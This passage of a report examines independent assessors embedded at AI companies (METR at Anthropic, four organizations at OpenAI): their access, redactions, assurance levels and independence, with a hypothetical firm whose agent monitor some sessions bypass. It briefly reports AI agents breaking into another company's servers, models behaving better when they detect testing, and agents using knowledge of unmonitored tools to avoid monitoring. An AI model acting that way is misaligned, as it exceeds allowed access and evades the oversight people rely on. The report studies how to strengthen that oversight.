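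Anthropic supplied METR's six-member team with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) describes the team's access to tools and systems as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

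Anthropic also works with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. It is in early discussions with several other organizations.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models; Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings; and Transluce, which builds tools for understanding what models do. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

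| Arrangement | What the assessors can see | Can the company block publication? | What the company can redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Top internal models and information the companies supplied | No, but it could withdraw silently beforehand | Any non-public information about itself |
| METR's study of research at Anthropic, August to October | Internal data, staff interviews and a private risk report | METR could share its main conclusions freely | Any non-public information |
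| Six METR staff at Anthropic | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | No | Certain sensitive findings |
| Four organizations at OpenAI | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | No, but it can request delays | Confidential information |

A company can greatly limit an assessor without having a veto. If Larkfield's agreement covered Heron 4 but not the tools that start agent sessions, the assessor could examine the monitor for a year and never come across the sessions that bypass it. Delays in publication also matter. If an assessor found in April that Heron 4 had been off for most of March, but the report didn't come out until the following spring, nobody who relied on the monitor in the meantime would have been able to respond.

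Staff also need to know what they may tell an assessor, as the dismissals at OpenAI showed. Even with access to every database, an assessor will miss a lot if employees are afraid to explain the data.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

The first major test of these terms came on November 5, 2026, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not whether Anthropic's monitoring or other safeguards were running. It is still useful here because it shows how much of an insider's evidence can reach the public.

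Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

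METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and wrote that it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests, on which Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

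Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information. It used this right, and also published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

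Readers can therefore follow the reasoning about the index but have to trust METR on the rest. This is a loss because other experts might have interpreted the redacted evidence differently. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Even some METR staff haven't seen the redacted evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, had not seen the unredacted report when she argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

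The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he also supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

METR's access revealed that Anthropic was less certain in private about one of its published claims. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

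The difference matters because a factor of two is part of Anthropic's test for when AI has dramatically accelerated its progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public sentence may well have been true, but someone with only the public report could not tell how close the number was to two or how unsure Anthropic was about it.

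METR could make redactions safer by publishing a hash of each full report, combined with a random number, on the day it releases the redacted version. If a regulator or court later obtained the full report, it could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the text since. The hash would not help readers who want to judge the evidence now.

### Four levels of assurance

In a paper from the auditing nonprofit AVERI, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to describe how much an audit establishes. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly examine particular systems. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organization, including its computers, security and decision-making. The table applies these levels to Larkfield.

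| Level | How the auditors work | What they could find at Larkfield | What they could miss | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on information from the company | A reported test score that doesn't match the records | A team still using Heron 3, if the records Larkfield hands over leave it out | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the whole company | That team, unrecorded exceptions and reviewers who skim | Sessions that appear in no record, or a well-planned deception | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
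| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted | Most gaps that nobody is trying hard to hide | A well-planned deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception | Forged attestations or a hidden system large enough to matter | Deception too small to affect the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 for the companies closest to the state of the art. They want developers to start trying out methods for the top two levels now, so the methods are ready when needed.

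None of the 2026 arrangements has an official rating, but their terms suggest which level each would receive. A review based only on a published document would be AAL-1 at best. METR's pilot was also mostly AAL-1 because it relied on information the companies chose to provide, although it looked at companies as a whole, which is a feature of AAL-2. The six METR staff at Anthropic could reach AAL-2 if they examine records themselves and cover monitoring, security and release decisions. Their colleagues who studied research at Anthropic had about that depth of access but used it to examine a single question. The level at OpenAI will depend on the agreed scope.

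Getting from AAL-2 to AAL-4 would require evidence the company can't produce by itself, such as attestations from hardware it doesn't control or recordings of its network traffic. Adding staff wouldn't be enough, because assessors who work on the company's machines see what those machines display, and a company that wanted to deceive them could change the display.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to AAL-2. The study at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, that comes to about $160,000, and six specialists working for a full year would cost $1.8 million. By comparison, METR announced in August that it had received commitments of around $71 million in six months.

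Qualified people are probably harder to find, since they need to understand frontier models well enough to notice what a company has left out. Brundage and colleagues say that training more auditors quickly without lowering standards is among the most urgent problems. They propose an accreditation program and a body modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee the auditors.

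### Whether access produces evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a common objection to these announcements. Six people can spend a year inside a company, with full access, and produce nothing an outsider could use. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face has its own interest in the subject because OpenAI's agents broke into its servers and it is in early discussions to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

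Cotra's objection is more fundamental. In Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that talk of verification is premature because AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks outsiders should mainly produce new evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risks and looking for ways to test them. They should then publish as much of that evidence as possible, so that readers don't have to trust their judgment. She expects three benefits:

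- Companies could learn from one another's safety work, which they struggle to share privately.
- Scientists outside the industry could join the discussion.
- Everyone could see which evaluators do careful work and which are too friendly.

She admits this has limits. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods, but not METR's code or the prompts it gave to the AI models it used.

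Her criticism fits some claims much better than others. "The overall risk is very low" is hard to test because there is no agreed way to measure the risk. Anthropic's statement that it monitors "most other forms" of internal agent use is easier to test, but finding one unmonitored form wouldn't disprove it. Larkfield's claim that Heron 4 scores every session is precise enough that one missed session would disprove it.

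An assessor inside a company can help turn a loose claim into a precise one. If Larkfield had written only that it "monitors internal agents", the assessor could ask it to say instead that Heron 4 scored at least 99.9% of the agent sessions that ran from January through March, with the total taken from the cloud provider's records. Larkfield might discover while writing this sentence that it doesn't have those records, which would be a useful finding.

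Brundage and colleagues would have auditors verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would also choose their own measures, so a company couldn't pass by making only claims that are easy to meet.

Like Tlaie and Farrell, Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings, because some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Such access would make evaluation results more meaningful, but an assessor can find out whether Larkfield ran its evaluations on time without it.

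The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations that includes METR and Transluce, has published a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. If enough evaluators insist on these conditions, a developer can't easily avoid them by hiring a less demanding evaluator.

### How independent the assessors are

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. Part of the evidence on independence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research center that hosts some AI company staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest if it were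 held to the standards that apply to accountants.

Other critics emphasize that assessors depend on the companies' goodwill. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI capabilities* notes that companies control evaluators' access, timing and confidentiality terms. Free use of models creates a similar problem. Several developers have given METR free access to their models, which it uses in its evaluations, research and engineering. Under Anthropic's criteria, an evaluator shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. A group that needs a developer's models for its daily work comes close to such dependence, even if it accepts no money.

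A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a critique by Torchbearer Community co-founder Gabriel Alfour, defends the overlap between evaluators and companies. The commenter argues that expertise is rare, that financial regulators also hire people from the firms they regulate, and that criticizing particular decisions is fairer than inferring bad behavior from personal connections. But the commenter takes seriously the worry that evaluators might stay quiet for fear of losing access.

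METR's published work is better evidence about its independence from Anthropic than its social ties are. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other problems, METR found that a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. In November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic again about the early warning threshold. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would probably have avoided both disputes.

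METR has also shown signs of caution. Its account of the pilot shows that it considered its relationships when deciding which redactions to contest. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that its May review did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the report. There is therefore good evidence that METR will publish conclusions a company dislikes, but less evidence that it will push to publish details the company wants withheld.

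Neither record answers Gyges's point about authority. METR can report that Larkfield's monitor was off, but it can't make Larkfield turn it on. METR once agreed with its critics on this, explaining in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

Brundage and colleagues suggest safeguards that don't depend on an evaluator's character. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. New ways of paying for audits would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

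Assessors can also become a security risk, since an outsider with an employee's access is an attractive target. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and another in which attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Keeping an assessor's work on company equipment reduces this risk but makes it easier for the company to watch the work.

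### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited banking as a precedent when he promised in September to bring in outside evaluators. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency stations examiners full-time at the largest national banks. The examiners attend meetings, read internal reports and talk to staff, much as METR's team can at Anthropic.

Federal law entitles bank examiners to look into all of a bank's affairs, so a bank can't negotiate the scope. The agency can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. Banks pay for their supervision through compulsory fees, and they can't end an examination whose findings they dislike. By contrast, Anthropic invited METR and could presumably ask it to leave. This difference underlies the question in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) of whether Anthropic's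 approach will create meaningful oversight.

METR can publish its findings, which is one advantage it has over bank examiners. Their reports are confidential, and the public usually learns about a bank's problems only if the regulator takes formal action or the bank fails. Bank examiners can do without publicity because the regulator has the power to act. METR has no such power, so its influence depends almost entirely on what it can tell other people. A redaction therefore reduces METR's influence more than it would reduce a bank examiner's.

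Legal authority doesn't guarantee results either. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings still open. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them. An AI regulator with resident examiners could fail in the same way, for example by noting every quarter that some sessions bypass the monitor and accepting the company's promise to look into it.

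As a compromise, assessors could publish what they can and give the full report to someone with the power to act. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending unredacted reports to company boards, executives and in some cases regulators. The White House accord already includes a promise to send reports to a board committee. A board can dismiss managers, but it also answers to shareholders, who may not want to delay a product launch.

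### An agreement for Larkfield

Larkfield and its assessor could close several of these gaps by contract, without waiting for a new law:

- The assessor can ask to see any system that starts, runs or records agent sessions, and publishes the number of requests that Larkfield refuses.
- Larkfield can redact trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but the report marks every cut, and a board committee and a regulator receive the full text.
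- Larkfield can delay publication by no more than 30 days.
- The appointment lasts two years. If Larkfield ends it early, the assessor can publish that fact and the reasons.
- Employees can describe any suspected violation to the assessor without asking permission.

The third term might need an exception for unfixed security weaknesses, because naming an unmonitored tool in a report would show an intruder or an AI agent how to avoid monitoring. The assessor could still immediately publish that a gap existed and how many sessions it affected.

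Redaction should be less of a problem for this kind of work than it was for METR's study of Anthropic's research. METR was studying how fast a company is improving its models, and the evidence for that is what competitors would most like to have. Larkfield's assessor has much less to redact. The findings that reviewers wrongly closed five of 300 sampled alerts and that managers left three of 15 exceptions off the official list reveal nothing about how Heron 4 works or how Larkfield trains its models.
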